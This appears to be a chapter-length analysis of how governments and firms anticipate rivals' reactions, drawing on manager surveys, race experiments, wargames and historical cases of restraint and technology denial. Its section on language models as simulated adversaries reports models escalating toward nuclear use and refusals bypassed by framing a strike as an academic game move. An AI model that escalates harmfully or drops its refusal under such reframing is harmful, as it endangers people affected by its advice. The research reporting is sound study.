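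The assumption that everyone knows the hazard is probably the least realistic. Researchers disagree widely about how dangerous advanced AI is, and each firm acts on its own estimate. If one firm thinks the hazard is 0.15 and the other thinks it is 0.08, the more optimistic firm concludes that only racing makes sense. The worried firm then races too, because slowing down alone would cut its value from 4 to 2. Evidence that persuaded the optimistic firm to accept 0.15 would make joint pacing possible without changing anyone's profits, though racing would still be an equilibrium.

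## Experiments and surveys on whether people anticipate rivals

In most game-theoretic models, each firm works out how its rival will respond before it chooses. Researchers have tested whether real people do this by interviewing executives, watching them run simulated companies and paying volunteers to play simple games.

### What executives mention

In *Reasoning About Competitive Reactions*, Montgomery, Moore and Urbany (2003) distinguished three ways a manager might think about competitors: describing what they have done so far, predicting what they will do next, and predicting how they will react to the manager's own move. The researchers were looking for predictions of reactions and expected to find few.

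In the first study, business students interviewed managers who had changed a price or launched a product in the previous year. The students asked what the main considerations had been, and then what questions the manager would ask before making a similar move today. The students didn't know the purpose of the research, so they had no reason to steer the conversation towards competitors. Of the 101 usable interviews, 57 were about pricing and 44 about new products.

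| Managers who mentioned | Past price change | Similar price change today | Past new product | Similar new product today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal factors, such as costs | 83% | 73% | 80% | 77% |
| Customers | 53% | 53% | 75% | 61% |
| Only competitors' past or present behaviour | 58% | 33% | 57% | 48% |
| Competitors' future actions, but not reactions | 11% | 11% | 7% | 2% |
| Competitors' reactions to the move | 5% | 18% | 2% | 5% |

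Most managers thought about competitors, but very few thought about how competitors would react. Three of 57 managers (5%) had considered reactions when making past price changes. Ten (18%) did so when they imagined making the decision again, and several said they regretted not considering reactions the first time. Managers in markets where competitors reacted quickly gave much the same answers as the others.

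The second study ruled out the possibility that competitors didn't matter. Its participants were 47 executives on a university programme who were playing Markstrat3, a simulation in which teams run competing companies and each team's results depend heavily on what the others do. The executives listed the factors they would consider in three decisions. They mentioned competitors' reactions in 17% of answers about cutting a price, 4% about entering a market segment and none about raising the advertising budget. Yet at least three-quarters of the executives mentioned competitors in some way for each decision.

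### Why managers leave reactions out

In the third study, 96 other managers saw the combined results and rated how well these matched their own experience, giving an average of 7.3 out of 10. They then explained the pattern in their own words. Montgomery and colleagues sorted the explanations into those suggesting that predicting reactions takes a lot of resources and those suggesting that it brings little benefit.

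Few managers mentioned the expense. About 12% said that information about competitors was hard to get, and about as many said that it was hard to analyse. Many more gave reasons to expect a low return:

- 90% said that internal factors were more important.
- 81% pointed to company culture, such as a focus on short-term results, a preference for things managers can control, and the need to justify decisions to colleagues.
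- 58% said that nobody could resolve the uncertainty about competitors.
- 53% said that customers were more important.

Only two of the 96 suggested that companies had little effect on one another. The emphasis on low returns surprised the researchers. They asked 101 people at research seminars to guess the answer, and most of them got it wrong too.

These percentages overstate the evidence for low returns. Managers who said that internal factors and customers are more important were nearly repeating the result they had just read. The answers about culture and uncertainty are more informative. A manager can defend a cost estimate in a meeting more easily than a guess about a competitor. Clausewitz's distinction between material results and effects on someone's will suggests that a government would have the same difficulty.

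The interviews also have limits. Managers may consider things they don't mention in a short conversation, and they may misremember past decisions. The students chose whom to interview, and the samples are small. The researchers also didn't measure whether managers who ignored reactions made worse decisions. Montgomery and colleagues cite two studies of real markets in which the most common response to a competitor's move was no response at all, so managers who see little return in predicting reactions may often be right. Managers were also more likely to mention reactions to price changes, which provoke competitors more than other moves do.

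### Reactions that managers didn't notice

Managers can learn from experience to expect reactions only if they notice them. Clark and Montgomery (1996), in *Perceiving Competitive Reactions*, studied whether they do, using an earlier version of the Markstrat simulation. Teams reported when they were reacting to a competitor and whether they thought competitors had reacted to them. The researchers compared the two sets of reports to see which reactions the targets had missed.

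The managers missed 79% of their rivals' reactions, according to Montgomery and colleagues. Missing a reaction significantly reduced a team's performance. Clark and Montgomery also found that late in the game, teams that perceived more reactions did better, whether or not their perceptions were correct. They suggested that some paranoia might help. Montgomery, writing later with Moore and Urbany, was more cautious and reported that paranoia neither helped nor hurt.

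This may help explain why managers expect so little from predicting reactions. If they notice only a fifth of the reactions to their moves, they will conclude from experience that competitors rarely react. When a plan then goes badly, they may blame the market or poor execution.

### Entering a crowded market

People can also foresee what rivals will do and still misjudge the result. In Camerer and Lovallo's *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), participants decided simultaneously whether to enter a market with room for only c of them, where c was 2, 4, 6 or 8 and known to everyone. Each entrant got a rank. The top c entrants shared $50, with more for higher ranks, and every other entrant lost $10. With four places, for example, the winners got $20, $15, $10 and $5.

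If E people enter and all the places are filled, the entrants together earn

50 − 10 × (E − c)

dollars. With four places, this falls to zero when nine people enter, and any further entry means that the group as a whole loses money.

Ranks were random in half of the 24 rounds, and in the other half they depended on how well participants did at puzzles or, in most sessions, at a quiz on sports and current events. Nobody learned their rank until the end. The random rounds serve as a baseline, because a participant who only enjoys gambling should enter equally often in both kinds of round.

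More people entered when ranks depended on skill, and the increase was largest among participants who had been told in the invitation that skill would affect their pay. Camerer and Lovallo called this "reference group neglect". People who volunteer for a quiz tend to be good at quizzes, but each volunteer seems to forget that the others are too.

Participants also guessed how many people would enter, and Camerer and Lovallo found that they mostly had not underestimated the number. Participants expected the average entrant to earn less in the skill rounds but still entered, presumably because they expected to do better than average themselves. They had not anticipated how strong their rivals would be.

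The result has not held up well in a wider group of participants. Six of the eight original sessions included only men. Danková and Servátka (2019), in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, followed the original design closely with 59 men and 59 women in New Zealand. They found only very weak evidence that skill-based ranking led to more entry, and volunteers who knew that skill would count entered less often. Women among these volunteers did worse on the quiz than the men and, sensibly, entered less often. In a second experiment, with an addition task that favoured neither sex, neither skill-based ranking nor advance notice made a difference. Danková and Servátka didn't repeat the all-male sessions, so the original result may still be true of men taking a sports quiz, but it can't support a general claim that people enter markets because they neglect their competitors.

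Collins, in *Overconfidence*, describes a 2007 experiment by Moore and colleagues in which too many people entered markets that looked easy and too few entered markets that looked hard. They gave too much weight to their own situation and too little to their competitors, who faced the same conditions. Neglecting rivals can therefore make a planner too timid as well as too bold. For example, a government might give up on a difficult technology without considering that its rivals find it just as difficult.

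### Levels of reasoning

Economists describe these differences as levels of reasoning. A level-0 player chooses without thinking about the other players, a level-1 player makes the best choice against level-0 players, a level-2 player does the same against level-1 players, and so on.

The standard illustration is a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players choose at random, their average is about 50, so a level-1 player picks 33 and a level-2 player picks 22. Repeating this reasoning indefinitely leads to 0, the equilibrium. In experiments, most people stop after one or two steps.

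Picking 0 is usually a mistake, however. If the average is 33, the winning number is 22, so the best player reasons exactly one step further than the others. The attacker choosing between Luttwak's two roads likewise does best to think exactly one step further than the defender. A planner can therefore go wrong by assuming either that a rival reasons perfectly or that the rival doesn't reason at all.

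The executives' answers fit this scheme loosely. A manager who considers only costs and customers is at level 0, and one who sets the best price given competitors' current prices is at level 1. One who predicts that competitors will change their prices in response is reasoning at least one step further. The fit is loose because players in the guessing game all choose at once, while a company's competitors can see its price cut before they respond.

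### A race between safe and unsafe development

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people respond to a rival over several rounds. They recruited participants online and put them in pairs to play two companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time and then saw each other's choice. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps.

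Each round also paid a few points:

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so its expected length was nine rounds. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. Only winners and tied players risked a setback, which would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

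The next table works out a player's expected points in a race of exactly nine rounds.

| Player's choices and rival's choices | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Player Unsafe once, rival always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Player always Safe, rival Unsafe once | 9 | 9 | 9 |

A single Unsafe choice is enough to beat a rival who always plays Safe, and it adds only a 10% chance of a setback even at the highest maximum risk. Players therefore have a strong reason to take at least some risk and to worry about being half a step behind.

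Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered the prediction that people would play Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. They found no clear difference. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups. The risk a player accepted in a separate gambling task didn't predict their choices either.

The researchers added the 10% group later, and its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from the other two groups may not be an effect of risk, because 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the others. Once the researchers controlled for nationality and other characteristics, they could no longer distinguish the difference from chance.

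They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Since they hadn't planned these analyses, the results are suggestions for later experiments to test.

- The rival's last move: a player was more likely to choose Unsafe if the rival had just done so. The odds more than doubled, which is enough to turn a 50% chance into about 70%.
- Race position: after a round in which both had played Safe, players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often than players who were behind.
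- First choice: people who began with Unsafe were somewhat more likely to choose it later.

The link with the rival's last move is the strongest of these, but it weakens to just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057) in the kind of statistical model the researchers had planned beforehand. That model allows some pairs to be more inclined to play Unsafe than others. Some of the apparent reaction may therefore come from pairs in which both players favoured Unsafe from the start.

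The evidence on race position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it isn't significant if the analysis leaves out the first choice. It also disappears after a player's own Unsafe move, and being ahead then goes with slightly more Unsafe play. All the participants had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much less risk people would take without one.

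If people do copy a rival's last move, Safe and Unsafe play are strategic complements, and one player's restraint can encourage the other's. But the experiment shows more about how people react than about whether they foresee reactions. A player who copies an Unsafe move may never have considered that the rival would copy it back. (Language models that played the same race each had their own way of responding to opponents, as Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) found in *Humans Are More Diverse*.)

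### What this can show about governments

The percentages themselves don't carry over to governments. A price change matters less than a war, and the online players were competing for a few pounds. Governments also employ people to study their rivals, which could make them better than most companies at predicting how rivals will react.

Having specialists may not be enough, though. Montgomery and colleagues' third study included 14 executives from research, corporate intelligence and consulting, nearly all of whom ran or had run a company's competitive intelligence. They found it as plausible as the other managers did that competitors' reactions are neglected. Of these executives and 16 trustees of a marketing research institute, 83% said that nobody could resolve the uncertainty about competitors, against 47% of the executive students. A government can likewise have good analysts but give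 little weight to their guesses about a rival when it has firmer numbers to consider.

Players in the race experiment couldn't talk, make agreements or inspect each other's work, as governments can, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. A government deciding whether to slow down AI development would also have to consider harm to other countries, pressure at home and more than one rival.

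The differences between kinds of decision are more likely to apply to officials than the percentages are. The managers in the third study thought people anticipate reactions to price changes more often because these reactions are visible, quick and easy to analyse. If officials think the same way, they should foresee a retaliatory tariff more readily than a rival slowly building its own factories, even when the factories matter more.

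## Wargames and simulated opponents

Very few of the managers Montgomery and colleagues interviewed had thought about competitors' reactions without prompting. Armed forces require planners to consider the enemy's reactions. Before a commander chooses a plan, officers play it through against someone acting as the enemy.

### Action, reaction, counteraction

A military staff usually drafts several possible plans, which soldiers call courses of action, and wargames each of them. In the version that Marine Corps University teaches, a turn covers one task, event or period of time, in this order:

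- Action: what the staff's own forces do.
- Reaction: how the enemy and the local population are likely to respond.
- Counteraction: what the staff's own forces do about that response.

The staff's own side moves twice in each turn because the wargame is meant to improve the staff's plan, not the enemy's. Including the local population makes the staff think about bystanders, who are easy to forget.

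US Army doctrine, as summarised in Small Wars Journal, has the staff list its assumptions and the known critical events and decisions before the first turn. The journal article criticised the relevant manuals for giving no examples of the procedure outside major combat, such as in counterinsurgency. Those cases resemble a trade ban more than a tank battle does, and their results depend most on how people respond.

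The officer who plays the enemy, normally from the intelligence section, prepares at least two enemy courses of action. The most likely one is the staff's best guess, and the most dangerous one is whatever would hurt the plan most, even if it is improbable. According to the Marine Corps Association's *What if…?*, the game should help the staff identify and refine both. Suppose the staff's side would lose 10 units to the most likely response, which has a 60% chance, and 100 units to the most dangerous one, which has a 10% chance. The expected losses are 6 and 10 units, so a staff that prepared only for the most likely response would neglect the larger risk.

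The staff also looks for decision points, moments when the commander will have to choose. For each one, Marine Corps University has the staff record an estimated time, the criteria for the decision, and the places to watch for signs. A government can write tripwires in the same way. A tripwire is a condition, set in advance, that obliges the planner to revise the plan once it is met. It should name a date, a measurement, who will take it, and what will change. People who have backed a plan can usually find a reason to dismiss bad news, so it helps to decide beforehand what will count.

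### Red teams and matrix games

An officer who helped write a plan may go easy on it when he plays the enemy. The U.S. Army Intelligence Center's *DST/Wargaming* (1994), a lesson script, therefore calls for an honest game with a strong enemy player. Many organisations give the job to a red team, a separate group that thinks as the adversary would and tries to defeat the plan. Wolfe's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) notes that red teams of human experts take a lot of resources, are hard to scale up, and depend on who is available and what biases they bring.

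Military staffs can use tables of firepower and movement to work out how a battle would go, but no such table exists for a supplier's reaction to an export ban. One alternative is a matrix game. A player states an action, its intended result and reasons it would work. The other players give reasons it wouldn't. An umpire weighs the arguments and sets the odds, and a die roll often determines the outcome. For example, the player for a rival country might say, "We rent chips in a neighbouring state, because its data centres need customers." Another player might object that the owners fear losing their American suppliers.

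Matrix games suit this subject because players must explain how each move would produce its effect, and others may challenge the explanation. But an articulate player can win an argument that the real government would lose, and the umpire's odds are still guesses.

### A technology ban over three turns

The invented chip ban from earlier can illustrate the procedure. Country A bans sales of AI chips to country B, which would otherwise have 100 imported and 15 domestic units of computing power a year. For simplicity, that baseline stays the same. A's actions in turns 2 and 3 are counteractions to what B did the turn before.

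| Turn | A's action | B's most likely reaction | B's computing power | B's most dangerous reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (first six months) | Bans chip sales to B | Rents 25 units abroad, smuggles 10 | 15 + 25 + 10 = 50 | Stops exporting a metal that A's factories need |
| 2 (to the end of year two) | Bans renting chips to B's companies | Rents 5 through front companies, smuggles 20 | 15 + 5 + 20 = 40 | Pays third countries to drop A's rules |
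| 3 (years three to five) | Inspects data centres in third countries | Smuggles only 10, but opens new factories | 45 + 5 + 10 = 60 | Blockades the island that makes most of A's chips |

The rental ban should remove 25 units, but B's reaction cancels 15 of them, an offset ratio of 60%. In turn 3 the inspections halve the smuggling, but B still has more computing power than before because its factories have opened.

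A staff that stopped after one turn would never have seen the factories. By turn 3, A can do little about them, because it would have had to block the sale of chip-making machines in turn 1, while B was still buying them. Playing the later turns lets the staff consider that decision several years earlier.

A could then set two tripwires. If A's trade ministry surveys data centres six months after the ban and finds B's companies renting more than 15 units abroad, A starts turn 2. If satellite pictures show before the end of year two that B is building factories for 30 or more units, A stops counting on a lasting lead and tries to trade the ban for an agreement while the ban still hurts B.

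### What wargames about AI have found

The most dangerous reaction in turn 3 resembles one from a game described in Time's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*. The players were racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Time describes as AI that can do almost any task better, cheaper and faster than a person. When the American team blocked all chip exports to China, the moderator said this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chip factories are. The moderator's judgement shows that the reaction is conceivable, but China's leaders had no part in that judgement.

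The longest-running game of this kind is Intelligence Rising. Four teams typically spend four to five hours playing governments, such as those of the US and China, and companies, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek (Axios, *Seeing the future of AI*, 2025). *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years. It reports that races were destabilising, and that players often reached international agreements but then had trouble making them hold. The rivals in this game do react to each other, but the findings are what the facilitators noticed, and the facilitators also decided how the simulated world responded.

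RAND, an American research organisation, runs shorter exercises on crises involving AGI. Girven, who works on the series, counts 52 two-hour sessions across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players a session. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of one scenario. Participants playing advisers to the US president first learned that China was spending $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked for government support.

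The participants' advice depended on what they believed about the technology. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to slow China down or speed up American work. Those who stressed safety risks were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have to bypass the government's usual procedures.

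### Whether wargames predict real behaviour

Everyone in those six sessions was on the American side, and the Chinese programme was scripted. The players could recommend sabotage or a treaty, but nobody played Beijing's response. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes another scenario, about a robot insurgency. In all four runs, the players again represented only a committee of American officials. These sessions are evidence of how Americans might react to China, so a Chinese planner might learn more from them about a rival's reactions than an American planner would. Girven says the goal is preparedness rather than prediction, which fairly describes what this design can do.

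Having someone play the enemy doesn't solve the problem if that person thinks like the planner. Scribner and Terhune (2013), two Marine officers, call this mirror imaging in *EMLCOA 2.0*: the assumption that the people under study process information and see the world as the analyst does. They think it is perhaps the most common trap in working out an enemy's most likely course of action. An American official who plays China can know a lot about its chip industry and still weigh risks as an American official would.

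Wargames are also rarely repeated many times. If a reaction has a one-in-three chance of occurring in each game, the chance of never seeing it is 67% in one game, 20% in four and 9% in six. Even 43 games would only give a good estimate of how those players act in that game, which may differ from how governments act.

The record of past games is mostly anecdotal. According to the U.S. Army Intelligence Center's script for students, Japanese officers who gamed the attack on Pearl Harbor found that it could lead to a battle near Midway, where Japan lost four aircraft carriers in 1942. The warning was good, but instructors tend to retell the games that came true. Benson (2012), in *21st Century Operations and the Art of War Gaming*, gives a less favorable example, quoting General Scott Wallace, who commanded an American corps in the 2003 invasion of Iraq and found the enemy "a bit different than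 the one we war gamed against".

### Language models as the adversary

A language model costs little to run and can play the same crisis a thousand times without tiring. It could also play a side for which no expert is available. Researchers have begun to test whether language models behave as real people do in these games.

In Wolfe's November 2025 test, 15 NATO defence attachés and senior officers played the alliance, and an older ChatGPT model played Russia. The crisis began with a Russian drilling platform in Norwegian waters and ran for five turns, which represented about 24 hours. The model's instructions assigned weights to Russian institutions and priorities and penalised escalation.

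The model kept up a coherent campaign. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard ships, protested at the UN, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression. The attachés were split over whether to press on or hold back, the kind of dilemma a good red team should create.

Experts on Russia nevertheless found the model too rational. It never made a nuclear threat or took a disproportionate step, a caution Wolfe attributes partly to the escalation penalty. Its pressure also rose step by step almost regardless of what NATO did, so some of its "reactions" would have happened anyway. This is a serious fault in a simulated adversary, since the planner wants to learn which part of its behaviour the plan causes. Wolfe ran only one game, and no human red team played the same scenario.

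Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, found almost the opposite. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the other's move and then acted simultaneously. Eight of their 30 options were concessions, ranging from minimal to complete surrender, and no model chose one in 329 turns. After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time.

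The forecasts were often good, but they failed when a deadline was close. GPT-5.2 held back in games without a deadline and lost all of them, but in games with one it escalated sharply and won 75%. Gemini twice cited GPT-5.2's habit of not following through just before GPT-5.2 chose an extreme nuclear option. GPT-5.2 in turn attributed Claude's habit of going further than it had announced to poor self-control, when Claude was doing it on purpose. Payne calls this projection, the same mistake as mirror imaging. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so he can't fully separate the two effects.

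Other studies also suggest that models tend to escalate. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier study in which all five models tested were prone to sudden escalation, and another in which models were most aggressive when they played the US. Payne cites a comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, in which models were significantly more aggressive than human national security experts. Wolfe's Russia was most likely so restrained because her instructions rewarded restraint.

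The wording of a prompt also matters. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gives nine models the same nuclear game with identical earlier moves and changes only the language of the prompt. Its full title suggests that models are less likely to recommend a strike when asked in Japanese. Several models refused to discuss a nuclear strike when asked directly, but all nine played when the question was presented as a move in an academic game.

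In August 2026, Pham and colleagues tested whether a model follows the game at all, using the race between safe and unsafe development that Fernández Domingos and Han had given to human players. They audited one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 685 questions.

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Recalling the rules | 97.4% |
| Looking up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Working out the current state from past moves | 37.0% |
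| Updating the state after a move | 22.2% |
| Calculating an expected payoff | 16.7% |

A planner who tested the model only on the rules would have found no problem, but the model could pick a plausible move every turn and still be wrong about who was ahead.

The researchers also replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. When P meant safe, the story wrapped around the game changed how the model played, in one comparison by 34 percentage points, but when Q meant safe, the story made no difference, although the game was the same. Pham and colleagues are cautious about this result because the test didn't fully separate the effect of the letters from other differences between runs, and the model had failed a comprehension check. Larger models may well track the game better, but a similar audit would be needed to show that.

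They also compared seven newer models with the human players. In the first five rounds, the models' average rate of unsafe play ranged from 17% to 83%, against 56% for people. GPT-5.4-nano came closest, at 54%, but the rival's previous move, which best predicted what people did, barely predicted what the model did. The human players also showed all eleven common patterns of play that the researchers identified, while most of the models showed only a few. Running one model a thousand times would therefore mostly repeat that model's habits.

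Wolfe's remedy for an overly rational Russia is to give the model a profile of the leader, including his tolerance for risk. Pham and colleagues' results suggest that the designer who writes the profile may then be deciding how the adversary reacts. They told models how much risk to accept, and unsafe play was 50 to 98 percentage points higher at the highest setting than at the lowest, depending on the model. The planner's own assumption would then look like a finding of the game.

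Replaying historical crises is an unreliable test of a language model because its training data probably includes how they ended. For now, a language model is most useful for suggesting more reactions for a human red team to consider, while ordinary software keeps track of the game, as it did in Pham and colleagues' experiments.

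## Past cases of unilateral restraint and technology denial

Past cases show what rivals actually did, while a wargame can only produce guesses. In three of the cases below, a government gave up weapons or tests and hoped its rival would do the same. In the other three, the US withheld a technology.

### The American renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme. His government thought the weapons had little military use, so it was not giving up much. Nixon also hoped to set an example, and a treaty banning the weapons soon followed. Leitenberg recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that Britain proposed banning biological weapons separately from chemical ones. The Soviet government opposed the idea at first, but changed its position in 1971 and signed the treaty in April 1972.

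Over the same period, Soviet leaders secretly decided to expand their own programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971. A top-secret edict of 1971 gave high priority to military biotechnology and set up Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as civilian. The expanded programme was by far the largest biological weapons programme in the world and ran for more than 20 years.

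Most of the reasons Zilinskas gives for the Soviet government's decision have little to do with Nixon, although it looks as if the government took advantage of American restraint. The Soviet Union had been working on biological weapons since 1928, and its military wanted to match almost any new Western technology. Its generals worried about war with China as well as with the US.

Soviet biologists had their own motive. Until 1964 the government had backed the false theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko and suppressed genetics, which left the country far behind. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a well-connected chemist, wanted money to catch up. Former weapons scientists credit him with saying that nobody would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". (The quotation may be apocryphal, as Zilinskas admits.)

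Nixon's decision to close the American biological weapons programme probably helped both sides of the argument in Moscow about such weapons. Some defence officials already thought biological weapons were useless to a country with nuclear ones, and the American closure may have strengthened their case. Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of the Soviet programme, probably replied that the Americans had lied and moved the work into companies and universities, a claim that closing known laboratories could not disprove. When four Soviet officials visited a former American weapons site in August 1972, their leader complained that the visit was superficial.

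Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) describes a book by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who think the Soviet generals' false belief that the US had kept its programme may have caused a massive expansion of anthrax production. But if the US had actually kept its programme, the generals would have had the same reason to expand. So the US renunciation probably provoked little or none of the Soviet build-up, although it failed to stop it. The evidence for this is thin, because the Soviet documents remain secret and the scientists who talked were not cleared to know about high-level decisions.

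### The Soviet test moratorium

Mikhail Gorbachev announced in July 1985 that the Soviet Union would stop nuclear testing on 6 August. The halt would last until the end of the year, and longer if the US also stopped. He said he wanted to break a "vicious circle" in arms control. He extended the halt several times, and it lasted about a year and a half.

The US kept testing. By the Soviet government's count, which the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported, it had carried out 24 tests by mid-December 1986, about one every three weeks. Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, give several reasons for the American refusal:

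- The US was in the middle of a nuclear modernisation programme that had begun in 1981, while the Soviet one had slowed.
- Reagan thought the Soviet Union had finished its tests and wanted to stop the US from catching up.
- Some officials suspected that Gorbachev was trying to constrain the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned defence against missiles.
- Officials remembered an earlier moratorium, which Nikita Khrushchev had begun in 1958 and abruptly ended three years later.
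- Gorbachev wrote to Reagan only a day before he told the world, so the offer looked like propaganda.

The American government also said it needed better verification before accepting limits on testing. In December 1985 Gorbachev offered to admit American inspectors if the US joined the halt. The offer was vague, but Time reported that it persuaded Reagan to reconsider his refusal to discuss a ban, and he suggested a meeting of experts. That month, however, he also concluded that the US would have to keep testing as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. The offer of inspections led to talks but not to a halt, so verification was not the main obstacle.

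Gorbachev also weakened his own threat to resume testing. According to a chronology in The Christian Science Monitor's *Ins and outs of Gorbachev's nuclear test ban*, he said in March 1986 that the moratorium would last until the next American test. The US tested on 10 April, and the Soviet news agency announced that the moratorium was over. After Chernobyl, Gorbachev extended it to August. This showed the US that it could test without the Soviet Union resuming. A firmer threat might also have failed, because the Reagan administration was so keen to test.

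The US would have tested at about the same rate without the Soviet moratorium, so the induced reaction was close to zero. If the goal was fewer nuclear explosions, the offset ratio was also close to zero, and there were fewer Soviet tests for 18 months. An internal Soviet proposal of December 1986, held by the Wilson Center (1986), recommended resuming tests only after the first American test of 1987, and at about the old rate. But Gorbachev wanted a joint halt and didn't get one, though he got some of the benefit later. Bidgood and Revill think the moratorium helped revive talks on test limits, which led to a joint experiment in measuring explosions in 1988 and the ratification of two older test treaties in 1990.

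How much the moratorium harmed the Soviet Union is disputed. The Soviet government complained of possible "grave damage" to its security, but according to a newsletter cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets to End Moratorium on Nuclear Testing*, NATO believed the Soviet Union had already done the tests it needed for two new missiles.

### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the US would scrap its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet government to do the same. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, added to them in January 1992.

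Both governments also had their own reasons to act. Hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August, the Soviet Union was breaking up, and nobody could be sure who would control the thousands of small warheads spread across its republics. The Soviet army had already begun to bring some of them home, and by mid-1992 the tactical warheads in the other former republics had been moved to Russia. Some of these withdrawals would have happened without Bush's offer. The offer probably had more influence on the decisions to remove weapons from ships and to promise to destroy them.

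The US also gave up little, because Germany had reunited and short-range weapons in Europe had little purpose left. Neither side agreed to inspections, and the US still doesn't know exactly how much of its promise Russia kept. Western estimates of the remaining Russian tactical arsenal range from 1,000 to 2,000 warheads. The withdrawals moved warheads to safer places, but they are weaker evidence that Russia gave up the weapons.

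### The British bomb

During the Second World War, British scientists helped build the atomic bomb, and Churchill and Roosevelt agreed that the two countries would go on cooperating after the war. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended most of that cooperation by forbidding Americans to share nuclear secrets with any other country. Congress wanted to put atomic energy under civilian control and keep the bomb from spreading. Most of its members didn't know about the wartime agreement, so Congress didn't consider how Britain, a bystander, would react.

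In January 1947, five months after the US Atomic Energy Act became law, the British government decided to build its own bomb. It tested one off Australia in October 1952, almost six years later.

Britain would probably have built or obtained a bomb even without the Act, and perhaps sooner with American help. The British government approved a reactor to make plutonium in December 1945, before Congress passed the Act. Margaret Gowing, the official historian of the British project, thought the decision to build the bomb came from a general assumption that a great power must have such a weapon.

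The Act may have had more effect on the kind of programme Britain chose. In 1949 the two governments discussed a joint programme with most of the production in America, but the talks collapsed after the British physicist Klaus Fuchs was exposed as a Soviet spy early in 1950. Without the Act, Britain might have accepted a similar arrangement from the start and built less of its own. Britain also used its independent success to regain access to American nuclear secrets. The US changed the law in 1958 and resumed sharing them, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb and the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite.

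### Supercomputers for India

In the 1980s India tried to buy American supercomputers made by Cray. The American government feared that Indian scientists would use them to design nuclear weapons and missiles. It allowed the sale of one machine for weather forecasting, which was less powerful than India had asked for and came with conditions on its use. India couldn't get others it wanted.

In 1988 the Indian government set up a new centre in Pune and gave it about three years to build a substitute. The centre launched PARAM 8000 in 1991. It linked many cheap British processors and divided the work among them, whereas a Cray used a few extremely fast processors that India could not make. American officials had restricted finished supercomputers more tightly than the ordinary parts needed to build a different kind.

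The substitute was worse for some purposes. Many small processors do well on problems that split into independent pieces, but poorly when each step has to wait for the last. Programmers also had to rewrite their software. But India gained a skilled team and later built a series of faster machines.

Some of this would have happened anyway. Indian aerospace researchers had started building a parallel computer in 1986, and engineers in many countries were building similar machines as processors got cheaper. The refusal probably brought India more money and urgency, and made one project famous. During the 1990s the US repeatedly raised the speed above which a computer needed a licence, largely because ordinary processors had become so fast. Faster processors would have weakened the control in this way even if India had done nothing.

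### Satellites on the munitions list

In 1995 and 1996, Chinese rockets carrying American-built satellites failed. American companies helped to investigate, and members of Congress concluded that their advice could improve Chinese missiles. To stop China learning from American technology, Congress moved commercial communications satellites to the munitions list from March 1999. Exporters then needed approval under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which also applied to American parts in foreign satellites.

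European manufacturers saw a chance to win business. The company that is now Thales Alenia Space designed "ITAR-free" satellites, which contained no controlled American parts, and by the mid-2000s its customers were launching them on Chinese rockets. Other buyers complained about slow licences and limits on what American suppliers could tell them, and buying from a European supplier solved those problems too.

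Industry figures commonly show the American share of satellite manufacturing falling from around two-thirds in the late 1990s to around half or less in the following decade. The exact numbers differ, partly because some figures cover all satellites and others only commercial ones, and some measure orders and others revenue.

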